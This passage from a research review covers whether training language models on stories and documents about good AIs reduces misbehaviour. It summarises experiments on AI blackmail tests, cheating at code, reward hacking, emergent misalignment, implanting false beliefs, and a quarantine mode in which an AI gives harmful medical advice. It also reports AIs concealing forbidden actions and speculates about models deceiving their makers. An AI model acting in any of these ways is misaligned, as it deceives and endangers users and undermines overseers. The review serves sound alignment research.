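Later training is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues followed their documents with demonstrations of the same principles. Documents may mainly help a model interpret later safety training, which OpenAI removed. But Anthropic's first set of stories reduced misbehaviour when followed only by generic chats, so documents can have an effect without targeted safety training. Those chats did not include long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. OpenAI's researchers concluded that, on tests unlike the documents, additional reinforcement learning mattered more than what the model had read.

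The type of text probably matters too. Geodesic's documents feature AIs with names such as Astra and Quill, each of which makes one decision and does not appear again. Anthropic's documents describe one character, often by name, across many situations, and the company then tests that character. A model may treat Geodesic's documents as facts about assorted machines and Anthropic's as a description of itself. Claude Sonnet 4's worse behaviour under other names suggests that names can make a large difference. OpenAI's researchers say that other kinds of text might work better, such as documents about a model's spec and examples of reasoning about it. Both are close to what Anthropic uses.

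Differences between the tests may explain even more of the disagreement. Anthropic relied mainly on its three honeypots, while OpenAI's agentic tests mostly covered secret rule-breaking and cheating at code, which Anthropic's story experiments didn't measure. Both companies tested for blackmail, and their results agree. OpenAI's model did substantially better at resisting blackmail after training on text about good AIs than without such training, and better than after training on text about bad ones. Perhaps both companies found that text about good AIs helps with dramatic temptations but does little for everyday cheating, and Anthropic reported mainly on the temptations.

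Researchers could settle much of this by exchanging materials. They could put Anthropic's stories through OpenAI's reasoning training. If the model then also cheated less at code, the difference would come from the text. If it again improved on blackmail and little else, the difference would come from the choice of tests. Training on Geodesic's documents with every AI renamed after the model would show how much the name contributes.

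Anthropic's own researchers don't consider the problem solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was writing in December about alignment training of all kinds, not stories in particular. The judgement carries some weight because it comes from the company with the most encouraging results, seven months after it published them. The blackmail test has also become less important as a measure of how Claude behaves in unfamiliar situations. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have since carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

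## Does later training undo what stories and documents taught?

The early benefits of training on documents and stories hardly matter if later training erases them. OpenAI's results suggest that it might, since most of the differences between its models faded with reasoning training. Anthropic's results are more encouraging.

### Four versions of a small Claude model

Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small Haiku-class model from Anthropic. The first had only ordinary supervised finetuning, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. The second trained on documents about Claude's constitution before the same finetuning, so the documents are the only difference from the first. The third and fourth also began with the documents but followed them with better demonstrations. One set of demonstrations was about avoiding harm, and the other showed the Assistant answering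 questions about its values and beliefs in line with the constitution.

All four versions then went through reinforcement learning on exercises that reward harmlessness. During the run, Kutasov and colleagues tested each version on the agentic misalignment evaluation, on questions about the constitution, and with an automated audit. The versions that started better aligned kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in behaving in actively admirable ways. The researchers concluded that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthen each other's effects.

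This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically erase what documents taught. But the rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents, so the later training put little pressure on the model to unlearn it. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that reward cheating. The experiment's documents were about the constitution, so it provides weaker evidence about stories.

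Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, and none of those models blackmails anyone in the test. All went through full commercial training, which suggests that good behaviour can survive it. However, Anthropic improved its demonstrations and its reinforcement learning at the same time. In one experiment, the team added tool descriptions and more varied system messages to ordinary chat exercises, and scores on the honeypots improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were never useful.

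Later training on unrelated material has had mixed effects. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, the advantage of the animal-welfare documents disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The researchers suspect this happened because they added the documents to a model that was already an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, further harmless finetuning weakened the effects of the assistant training and moved the models back towards the misalignment rates they had after midtraining, so the documents' effects outlasted those of the assistant training.

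### A clerk with two possible motives

Baines and colleagues, mostly at the research group Arcadia Impact, studied what happens when a little of the later training contradicts the documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. A clerk might be motivated either to follow a charter or to maximize profit. The charter first rules out unqualified crews, then favours the crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. It never mentions cost. Maximizing profit means choosing the cheapest crew, because the payment for each voyage is fixed.

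In one example, a harbour clerk on the night shift needs a crew of three sailors for a five-day voyage that has a difficulty of 4 and requires experience with tides. Five crews have bid, but only Kest's has a skill rating of 4 or more, so the charter requires the clerk to choose Kest. Kest charges 40 coins to get ready, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for the tide work, a total of 405. The next cheapest crew, Uvara's, would cost 510, so a clerk who cares only about profit would also choose Kest. The model learns to reply with a single line assigning the voyage to Kest. That line reveals no more about the motive behind it than Tern's note about handover and open shipments did.

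The researchers could make the motives conflict just by changing prices. If Kest charged 240 coins to get ready, the total would be 605. Kest would still be the correct choice under the charter, but Uvara would be the profitable one.

Before using any demonstrations, the researchers trained one copy of a base model on documents about clerks who follow the charter, a second on documents about clerks who maximize profit, and a third on ordinary text. The documents about clerks included memos and blog posts. Some gave reasons, for example that nobody could later check whether an assignment was lawful if clerks could consider a crew's distance from the dock. The main versions of the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters), received 190 million tokens of this training. The researchers then gave the models general assistant training, followed by 8,192 demonstrations of the task.

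### What 164 demonstrations changed

When both motives fitted every demonstration, the documents largely determined which one the model acted on. In tests where the motives conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, while the model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) with ones in which the motives conflicted and the clerk chose profit. The model trained on charter documents now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The table gives the share of test voyages that each version of GLM-4.5-Air assigned according to the charter.

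| Demonstrations | After charter documents | After ordinary text | After profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fit both motives | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% favour profit | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| 2% favour the charter | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

The charter documents still had a small effect after the contrary demonstrations, since the model trained on ordinary text followed the charter only 5% of the time. The profit documents had a more lasting effect. After 164 demonstrations that favoured the charter, the model trained on them still chose profit slightly more often than the charter, 46% against 38%. This may be because models tend to favour saving money anyway, since even the model trained on ordinary text chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's when its demonstrations fitted both motives.

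Training on more documents barely helped, raising the rate at which the model followed the charter after the contrary demonstrations from 13% with 190 million tokens to 17% with a billion. The same demonstrations lowered the rate from 75% to 5% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 65% to 9% in a 12-billion-parameter one. In the smallest Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, the documents had no effect even before the demonstrations.

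In the main tests, the charter's crew cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. When all the demonstrations fitted both motives, the model trained on charter documents kept choosing the charter's crew as the researchers raised its price. After the 164 contrary demonstrations, it chose that crew much less often as the price rose.

### Endorsing the charter while choosing profit

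The change barely showed in conversation. Baines and colleagues compared the two models trained on charter documents, one with the contrary demonstrations and one without. They did about equally well on a multiple-choice quiz about the charter and recited similar amounts of it when asked how they would pick a crew. They were also about equally likely to apply its rules where they didn't belong, such as to a choice between two equally qualified nurses.

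The researchers also asked the two models about dilemmas outside shipping. In one, a fairness policy promises the next order to a supplier whose orders the firm has cancelled twice, but another supplier is cheaper. The models chose the rule over profit at similar rates, even though one of them now usually chose profit when assigning crews.

Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, and they took this as a sign that the models had absorbed it. In the shipping task, however, a few demonstrations rewarding a different choice were enough to make the model stop acting on principles it could still state. A developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed this change.

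In a method called grafting, researchers train a base model on documents, record how its parameters changed, and add the same changes to a finished assistant that never read the documents. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports that the beliefs carry over to the assistant, and suggests that assistant training mostly changes something other than this knowledge. If so, the 164 demonstrations could have changed how the model chose crews without changing what it knew about the charter.

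Baines and colleagues also tried to restore the charter's effect with reminders. Telling a model to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the charter by name, made no significant difference, but listing all the rules in the prompt helped. In another experiment, they added a sentence to each demonstration, such as one stating that the clerk had acted "under the Charter", and this had no strong effect. Advocates of demonstrations that include explanations could fairly reply that a stock phrase explains little.

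### Why so few examples were enough

Only 2% of the demonstrations could distinguish the two motives, and all of them favoured profit. They could outweigh 190 million tokens because the other 98% gave no information about which motive was right.

The earlier calculation with Bayes's rule makes this clearer. Suppose the documents leave odds of 13 to 1 in favour of the charter, which is roughly the ratio of the model's choices before the contrary demonstrations. Suppose also that a clerk acts on its motive 90% of the time and makes the other choice 10% of the time. Each contrary demonstration is then nine times as probable if the clerk wants profit, and the odds become

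$$13 \times 1^{8028} \times \left(\frac{1}{9}\right)^{164}$$

As before, the ambiguous demonstrations leave the odds unchanged, and two contrary ones are enough to reverse them. To withstand all 164, the documents would have needed to create odds of more than $10^{156}$ to 1. On this account, it is more surprising that the documents still had any effect.

In a further experiment, 10% of the demonstrations favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and 80% fitted both. This mixture removed most of the documents' effect. If the charter and profit were the only possible motives, the opposing examples would have cancelled out and the documents would have decided the outcome. A third possibility, that the clerk sometimes follows the charter and sometimes profit, can explain the result. A clerk who does each half the time produces a given pair of opposing choices with probability $0.5 \times 0.5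 = 0.25$, compared with $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ for a clerk who follows a single motive 90% of the time. Ten such pairs favour the inconsistent clerk by a factor of about 27,000, and the training data contained over 800 pairs.

A real model doesn't literally calculate odds, but the comparison suggests that a small share of bad examples is most dangerous when the good examples would also fit the wrong motive. Demonstrations that clearly favour the intended motive should protect better than additional documents. Baines and colleagues didn't test a mixture in which most demonstrations clearly favoured the charter and only a few favoured profit, which would be closer to a careful developer's data.

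### Rules that no demonstration used

Documents could also help teach principles that the demonstrations leave out. The charter has seven rules that can decide between crews, and all seven appeared in the documents. The researchers wrote demonstrations in which only five of these rules ever decided the outcome. The other two were a limit on voyages per week and a tie-break based on how often a crew had recently been passed over. This time, every demonstration clearly favoured the charter over profit.

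Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the charter documents. The documents helped with the other two rules, but neither model followed those reliably. When one of the two decided the right answer, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time after the charter documents and 19% after ordinary text. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

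The improvement partly depended on worked examples, which appeared in about half the documents. In one, a memo corrects an operator who assigned a voyage to the wrong crew and compares the records of all four candidates. When the researchers replaced such documents about the two undemonstrated rules with general descriptions of the same length, the improvement shrank in both models.

A similar experiment on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model removed the worked examples for every rule. After demonstrations that fitted both motives, the model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% after the usual documents and 22% after ordinary text. Removing every example might have lowered the 37% figure further, because one of the replacement documents still briefly compares a crew passed over three times with another passed over once.

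This supports using stories over purely abstract explanation, because a story is a kind of worked example. The story about Tern shows how the rule against misusing private mail applies to one email on one day. But the memo about the four crews has almost no plot, so the benefit seems to come from seeing a rule in use rather than from narrative.

The results were more discouraging for an invented programming language. The researchers wrote documents about "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons and a negative index removes an item from a list. They demonstrated four of its rules in up to 1,024 examples and left out four others. After the demonstrations, GLM-4.5-Air used the omitted rules in 50% of the problems that required them, down from 75%. The rate fell from 60% to 24% in one Gemma model and from 48% to 9% in the other.

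No demonstration broke the omitted rules, so contradiction can't explain the decline. Perhaps the models learned from a thousand programs without these features that Python 4 programs don't use them. If the same happens with values, demonstrations of honesty and politeness could weaken a principle about accepting shutdown because they never cover it.

### Rewards instead of demonstrations

Baines and colleagues also replaced the demonstrations with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous voyages. They used grafting to add the documents' effects to a Gemma 4 model that could already reason. They report that after ordinary finetuning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34%, though their full table gives a smaller difference (40% against 20%). After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was only 8%, and all the models chose profit slightly more than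 half the time.

Both motives led to the same answer in training, so the rewards didn't favour profit. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever successful strategy the model already tends to try. This model leaned towards the cheapest crew from the start, so it would have earned most of its early rewards by choosing it.

When the model could reason in writing, the documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one after. The model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them.

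Reinforcement learning did better with Python 4. A reasoning model's use of the omitted rules rose during training instead of falling, but it levelled off at about 20%, while its use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%. This model used hardly any of the rules at the start, so its use of them had less room to fall than in the earlier models.

### How much this says about real assistants

Baines and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions rely on a single training run. This matters little for the main result, because a fall from 90% to 13% is very large and similar falls occurred in three models. The 11-point improvement in Gemma on the undemonstrated rules is less certain and might be smaller or larger in another run.

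The artificial setting is a more serious limitation. The researchers chose a fictional world so that pretraining wouldn't already have taught the models what to do there. But a vast amount of human writing supports honesty and respect for privacy, whereas nothing outside the documents supports breaking a tie by registry rank. Later training might therefore undo a model's adherence to the charter much more easily than its honesty. However, the retest of model spec midtraining used more realistic values, and there too a few contrary responses did a lot of damage.

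Baines and colleagues admit that companies may also have better methods. Kutasov and colleagues combine their documents with demonstrations that argue at length for the right choice, while the shipping demonstrations were one line each. A company might also find and remove the contrary examples before training.

Filtering has its own limits, as Dixit found with records of harmless agent actions. Training on examples that are good in their own setting can also cause bad behaviour elsewhere. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) finetuned Llama and Qwen models only on well-behaved examples, then tested them in settings where the same behaviour was inappropriate. Misaligned answers about gender equality rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%, depending on the model. For privacy, they rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%.

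### Documents that prepare a model for bad training

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to limit what a model learns from bad training, rather than make good values withstand it. They invented a word, added it to the model's vocabulary as a single new token, and wrote documents defining it as the name of a quarantine mode. In these documents, AIs may behave badly in quarantine mode so that researchers can study them, but they behave well everywhere else.

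In one document, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm. The AI, which is in quarantine mode, suggests ibuprofen and waiting. In a note, a researcher then explains that the AI would normally tell the user to get emergency help and gave the dangerous answer only because of the mode.

The team trained a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia base model on 300 million tokens of such documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, then on 200,000 ordinary conversations. After that, they trained it on about 18,000 conversations in which a system message puts the Assistant in quarantine mode and the Assistant gives harmful advice about health, money or extreme sports. In some versions, the harmful answers were also in German or Shakespearean English. The team wanted the model to keep the style but not the harmfulness.

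When the researchers removed the invented word from the prompt, the model gave harmful advice on 21% of new questions of the same kind. A model with the same system messages but no documents did so on 49%. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The German and Shakespearean styles still carried over to ordinary conversations.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents about well-behaved AIs had not consistently protected models against training on the same kind of harmful advice. Bayes's rule suggests why the quarantine documents did better. Documents that praise good AIs only raise the initial odds that the Assistant is good, and enough bad examples can overcome any initial odds. The quarantine documents change how the bad examples count as evidence. If a good AI in quarantine mode is as likely to give harmful advice as a bad AI is, each harmful answer multiplies the odds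 by 1, so no number of them changes the odds.

The content of the documents explains only part of the effect. Some control models were trained on documents saying that AIs in the special mode relate everything to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge. These models also became less misaligned than the baseline, but the reduction was smaller. Having a separate mode in the training prompts may help even if the documents never connect it with harm.

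Inoculation prompting is a much simpler method that requires no special documents. During the bad training, developers add a system message that tells the model to give dangerous advice, and they remove it afterwards. This reduced harmful advice more than the quarantine documents did and reduced broader misalignment by about as much.

In one reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded only harmful advice, models trained on the most varied quarantine documents stayed close to zero misalignment outside the mode in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But when training also rewarded following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better. Adding similar formatting instructions to the test questions brought back some of the misbehaviour in the models trained on documents.

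The harmful advice was also not well confined to quarantine mode. Telling the finetuned model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode", without the invented word, raised harmful advice from 21% to 51%. Even "simulation mode" raised it to 43%. A company's ordinary instructions could easily contain such a phrase by accident.

More documents eventually made the results worse. In a separate series of models, harmful advice fell to 26% with 300 million tokens of documents but rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a model may learn the bad behaviour in these documents better than the condition attached to it. The settings that worked at 120 billion parameters didn't work consistently at 30 billion, and at 550 billion they reduced broader misalignment but not harmful advice. A developer would have to retune the method for each new model.

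## The risks of training on stories

A story with a villain carries the same kind of risk as the quarantine documents, because a model might learn what the villain does without learning that it was wrong.

### Condemned villains

Imagine the Tern story as a cautionary tale. Tern blackmails Marek, the firm finds out and shuts Tern down, and the narrator calls the blackmail a betrayal. If $s$ is the situation in the inbox, $b$ the blackmail and $c$ the condemnation, the model learns to predict both events from the situation:

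$$p(b, c \mid s) = p(b \mid s)\, p(c \mid s, b)$$

Training increases both factors. Increasing the first makes the model more likely to respond to an inbox like Tern's with blackmail. Increasing the second teaches the model that people condemn blackmail, which it already knew from pretraining. A model with a real inbox acts before anyone condemns it, so learning about the condemnation helps only if the model thinks ahead to the consequences or if the condemnation changes which characters it imitates.

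Experiments on factual claims give some reason to worry. *Negation Neglect*, a 2026 study, found that models trained on documents that deny a claim can fail to learn the denial. For instance, a model trained on articles explaining that cakes don't bake at 450 degrees might come to believe that they do.

Slocum and colleagues had seen something similar with warnings. They began every false document with a sentence saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. Neither warning made much difference, except for the most implausible claims. Yet the models easily spotted the warning when asked whether such documents were trustworthy. Either they didn't use this ability during training, or they used it and absorbed the claims anyway.

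One instruction did work when the researchers switched from documents to chats. They gave the model the false facts in a system message and told it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the message, the model no longer believed the claims. They think this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary beliefs. The same instruction at the top of a document was only partly effective.

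Correcting a false text seems to work better than attaching a warning to it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used Facebook posts from January 2020 which said that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. After training on the misleading posts, the model asserted in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after the neutral text. The figure for the misleading posts varied between training runs, from 2 to 8 answers out of 12.

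The models often lost the inflated number but retained the claim about arrests. In another test, they learned the claim from misleading wording about arrests even when the posts gave the true count of 24. A model might similarly lose the details of a villain's scheme but retain the idea that a threatened AI fights back. Narrative could make this worse, since *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* notes that models act on false facts more often when the facts are written in a narrative style.

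All of this evidence concerns facts. A model can know that villains blackmail people without blackmailing anyone itself, and nobody seems to have tested whether a story that condemns its villain still teaches the villain's conduct. The closest experiments have mixed results. In *Story Imprinting*, the Assistant picked up the habits of dismissive characters much less often than those of helpful ones, but the model had still learned them. Documents about badly behaved AIs did not make OpenAI's final model worse. But *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that finetuning two small models on the responses of an "evil" character made them strongly misaligned, while finetuning on incorrect advice had almost no effect. In that experiment the models gave the evil responses themselves and no narrator condemned those responses, so it shows how readily a model takes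 on a villain's traits when nothing discourages it.

The sabotage stories in *Story Imprinting* would make a good test. Researchers could add an ending in which the other character discovers the sabotage and everyone condemns the helper, then check whether the Assistant still gives harmful advice to rude users. They could also put the condemnation before the sabotage, so that the model predicts the bad advice from a context that already includes the condemnation.

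### Whether models will distrust their makers

A different objection applies even to stories in which everyone behaves well. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum essay that describes itself as speculative, argues that the method may work on moderately capable models but fail on more capable ones.

Language models are good at working out where a text came from, so a capable model should recognize that its stories about admirable AIs are machine-written, especially as nothing else in its training text refers to them. It would then need a character that fits this discovery, and it could find one in fiction. In the essay's parable, parents who decide that the world is full of dangerous knowledge teach their children a false picture of it. The children learn the truth, break free and fight to liberate others. *The Matrix* has a similar plot. A model that identified with such a rebel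 would be inclined to deceive its developers.

The essay accepts the main premise of training on stories, that models adopt characters from what they read, but argues that developers don't get to choose which character the model finds most fitting. It recommends honest training data instead, and gives Claude's constitution as an example because the constitution sets out ethical principles without trying to change what Claude believes about the world.

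No experiment has yet shown the effect. One reader of the essay replied that a model with no good example to start from would be more likely to resent its later training than a well-disposed model would be to resent its earlier training. The reader also said that developers don't need to deceive the model, because they can label the stories as synthetic and explain what they are for. The essayist agreed that this would take little effort and be worthwhile.

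Slocum and colleagues found that models learned from documents despite warnings, which suggests that labeling stories as invented wouldn't stop models from learning from them. The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document finetuning, and when they then used the method on that model, it adopted the false beliefs just as strongly. But if a note saying that a text is invented doesn't stop a model from learning it, a note in a cautionary tale saying that the conduct is wrong may not either. Developers should also avoid labels that ask the model to pretend a story is true, because the instruction to pretend was the one that prevented learning.

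The essay's author had two answers. One was that the most implausible claims in Slocum and colleagues' experiments remained fragile, and that models represented them differently from real knowledge. As models form a more accurate picture of the world, documents about perfectly behaved AIs might come to seem equally implausible. The other was that alignment pretraining uses hundreds of times more synthetic text than those experiments did, so its effects could differ. For the same reason, Slocum and colleagues' finding that a source's credibility makes little difference might not hold for alignment pretraining.

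Another reader doubted that the timing would work, because a model would have to either recognize the stories while training on them, when it knows little about its own situation, or remember them in detail later. By then it would probably also have trained on other synthetic documents, perhaps including some that teach it about machine learning papers, and would have no obvious reason to single out the stories. The author replied that these documents make claims about the world, unlike exercises that teach a skill.

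If that distinction matters, it favours fiction over the other kinds of synthetic document. A story presented as fiction doesn't deceive anyone, unlike an invented research paper or an invented news report about Claude's recent behaviour. Anthropic's first set of stories was plainly fictional and still reduced misbehaviour, so developers may not need documents that pretend to be real.

There is some evidence that synthetic documents affect a model's sense of what is real. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the researchers had models complete the sentence "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is", and did the same for 24 real things, other famous fictional ones and some that they had made up. Their measure was

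$$\bar{p}(\text{real} \mid \text{real things}) - \bar{p}(\text{real} \mid \text{fictional things})$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of the answer "real". A score of 1 means that the model separates the two groups perfectly. Ordinary synthetic document finetuning on a single false fact weakened this ability. A model whose training documents each followed a system message stating the relevant fact kept most of it, perhaps because the message gave the model somewhere to put the invented material.

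A poorer sense of what is real is a different problem from distrust. Slocum and colleagues' results even suggest less distrust after training. Before training, Llama rated most of their documents as obviously machine-written. Afterwards, it rated documents on the false topic it had been trained on as more realistic, and for some plausible claims it rated them above ordinary web pages. However, the essay's worry is about much more capable models. A more direct test would train a strong model on labelled and unlabelled versions of the same stories, later show it how the stories were made, and check whether its behaviour got worse.

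### Stock plots

A third risk is that language models used to write the stories tend to write the same one repeatedly. In Google DeepMind's early documents, that story was often about a critic who realizes that Gemini was right. The team called this a "conversion arc" and told the model writing the documents to avoid it. It also banned "propaganda", meaning vague corporate praise of the AI with little to back it up. The researchers expect other models to repeat different plots, so a developer can't simply copy their list of what to avoid.

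Repetition matters because a model learns from the dataset as a whole. Google DeepMind argues that a model trained on too many examples of the form "if X then Y" will just learn "always do Y". Here X is a situation and Y is a trait that suits it. This is how Gemini came to ask users to clarify even "What is 1+1?"

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that X holds in a fraction $q$ of the examples, and that Y is right in those and wrong in the rest. A model that ignores the situation does best by choosing Y with probability $q$, and its average loss is then

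$$H(q) = -q \log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

A model that checks the situation can reduce its loss to zero, so $H(q)$ is the most it can gain by learning the condition. The gain is 0.69 per example if half the examples call for Y, 0.056 if 99% do, and zero if all do. In stories, the equivalent of X might be a temptation. If every office AI in the training stories finds compromising information in its inbox, the model gains little by learning what an ordinary inbox looks like. Stories in which the inbox contains nothing compromising would help teach the difference.

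Google DeepMind developed a three-pass method for finding such patterns. First, a language model reads several batches of training examples and lists the structures, turns of phrase and behaviours that recur within each batch. The second pass merges duplicates and keeps only patterns found in more than one batch. The third turns each remaining pattern into a question for an automatic grader, which measures how often the pattern occurs in a larger sample and counts loose and unmistakable matches separately. The method works on documents as well as chats, and it takes fewer resources than discovering a problem after training.

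The researchers developed the method partly to explain why Gemini was doing worse on the test with a deluded therapy client. They found that many demonstrations opened by validating the user's feelings, and suspected that this led the model to accept whatever the user said next. To check, they retrained the model without those demonstrations. The share of its responses that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, but it endorsed delusions about as often as before. Removing demonstrations that opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise had a similar result, reducing such openings from 52% to 41% of responses.

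The experiment shows that a model can pick up a stylistic habit without any change in its safety scores, so a developer who looked only at the scores would miss the habit. It also shows that a plausible explanation of how a pattern causes harm can be wrong. Google DeepMind notes that documents can convey what a good response is like without also teaching the formatting habits of synthetic chats.

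Training on documents can also make a model repeat details from them where they aren't relevant. In *your model organisms might be fried*, researchers at Arcadia Alignment examined models that others had trained to have hidden quirks so that people could practise detecting them. Some of these models had trained on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI from a fictional company called Nexus. One or both names appeared in 15.2% of 18,584 responses. In a sample of 300 responses that mentioned either name, 41% were to prompts unrelated to AI or technology. A model trained on thousands of stories about Tern might bring up shipping firms in the same way.

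Slocum and colleagues reduced a similar problem, in which their models tended to mention the false fact in answers to unrelated questions. They mixed their documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and began each document with a fixed tag that they excluded from the loss. Changing the characters' names from story to story should also help, although a developer who wants the model to identify with one character has a reason to keep the name the same.

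### Lessons nobody intended

Even a varied and well-written set of stories could teach a model something its writers never noticed, as the helper's distaste for spreadsheets showed. Demonstrations carry this risk too. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 by finetuning GPT-4o to write insecure code.

A talk about the work, *Emergent Misalignment*, describes how the researchers narrowed down the cause. Finetuning on secure code had no such effect. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, suggesting that the training had not simply removed its safeguards. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

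Harmless material can also have odd effects. *Story Imprinting* describes later work by Betley and colleagues in which finetuning on archaic bird names led a model to behave as if it were living in the 19th century, even though a check of the dataset would have found no dangerous content.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) helps explain why narrow training has such broad effects. Learning to behave badly in general gives a lower loss and withstands disturbance better than learning to behave badly only in the training situations, so training tends to produce the general behaviour. Adding a KL penalty to the loss can produce the narrow version instead. Google DeepMind's "always do Y" is a milder case of the same tendency, since the general rule is again easier to learn than the conditional one. The tendency can also help developers, because a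 model that learns general decency from a few stories generalizes in the same way.

Emergent misalignment nearly disappears when users ask for the insecure code and give a reason, which suggests that a stated reason can change what a model learns from bad behaviour. Stories and documents have plenty of room for reasons, which may be an advantage, but *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that reasons given in separate documents can have the opposite of the intended effect. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents arguing that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. They then used reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, so that the model learned to cheat.

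The documents had apparently worked, since the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debates before it learned to cheat. Yet afterwards it was more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without being trained on the documents. Its average misalignment score was 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Inoculation prompting, which gives the reason in the prompt during the cheating training, prevented the problem in models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

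Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment they were meant to break. If so, this resembles the failure to learn a denial, since the documents mentioned the two together thousands of times while denying that they were linked. Models trained on other documents, which linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, did adopt those views after learning to cheat. The researchers conclude that documents are better at creating new associations than at overriding old ones. This might be why O'Brien and colleagues had some success with an invented word, and it is a reason to show in stories what a good AI does instead of arguing that AIs aren't what people fear.

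Reading the stories before training won't catch every unintended lesson. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, and that most such data was fiction and role-play. So developers also need to test the trained model, preferably by comparing it with one trained on neutral stories of the same length, as Truthful AI did with its spreadsheets. The tests should cover attitudes and habits that the stories never mention, because a model that has learned to resent its work may still do it well.
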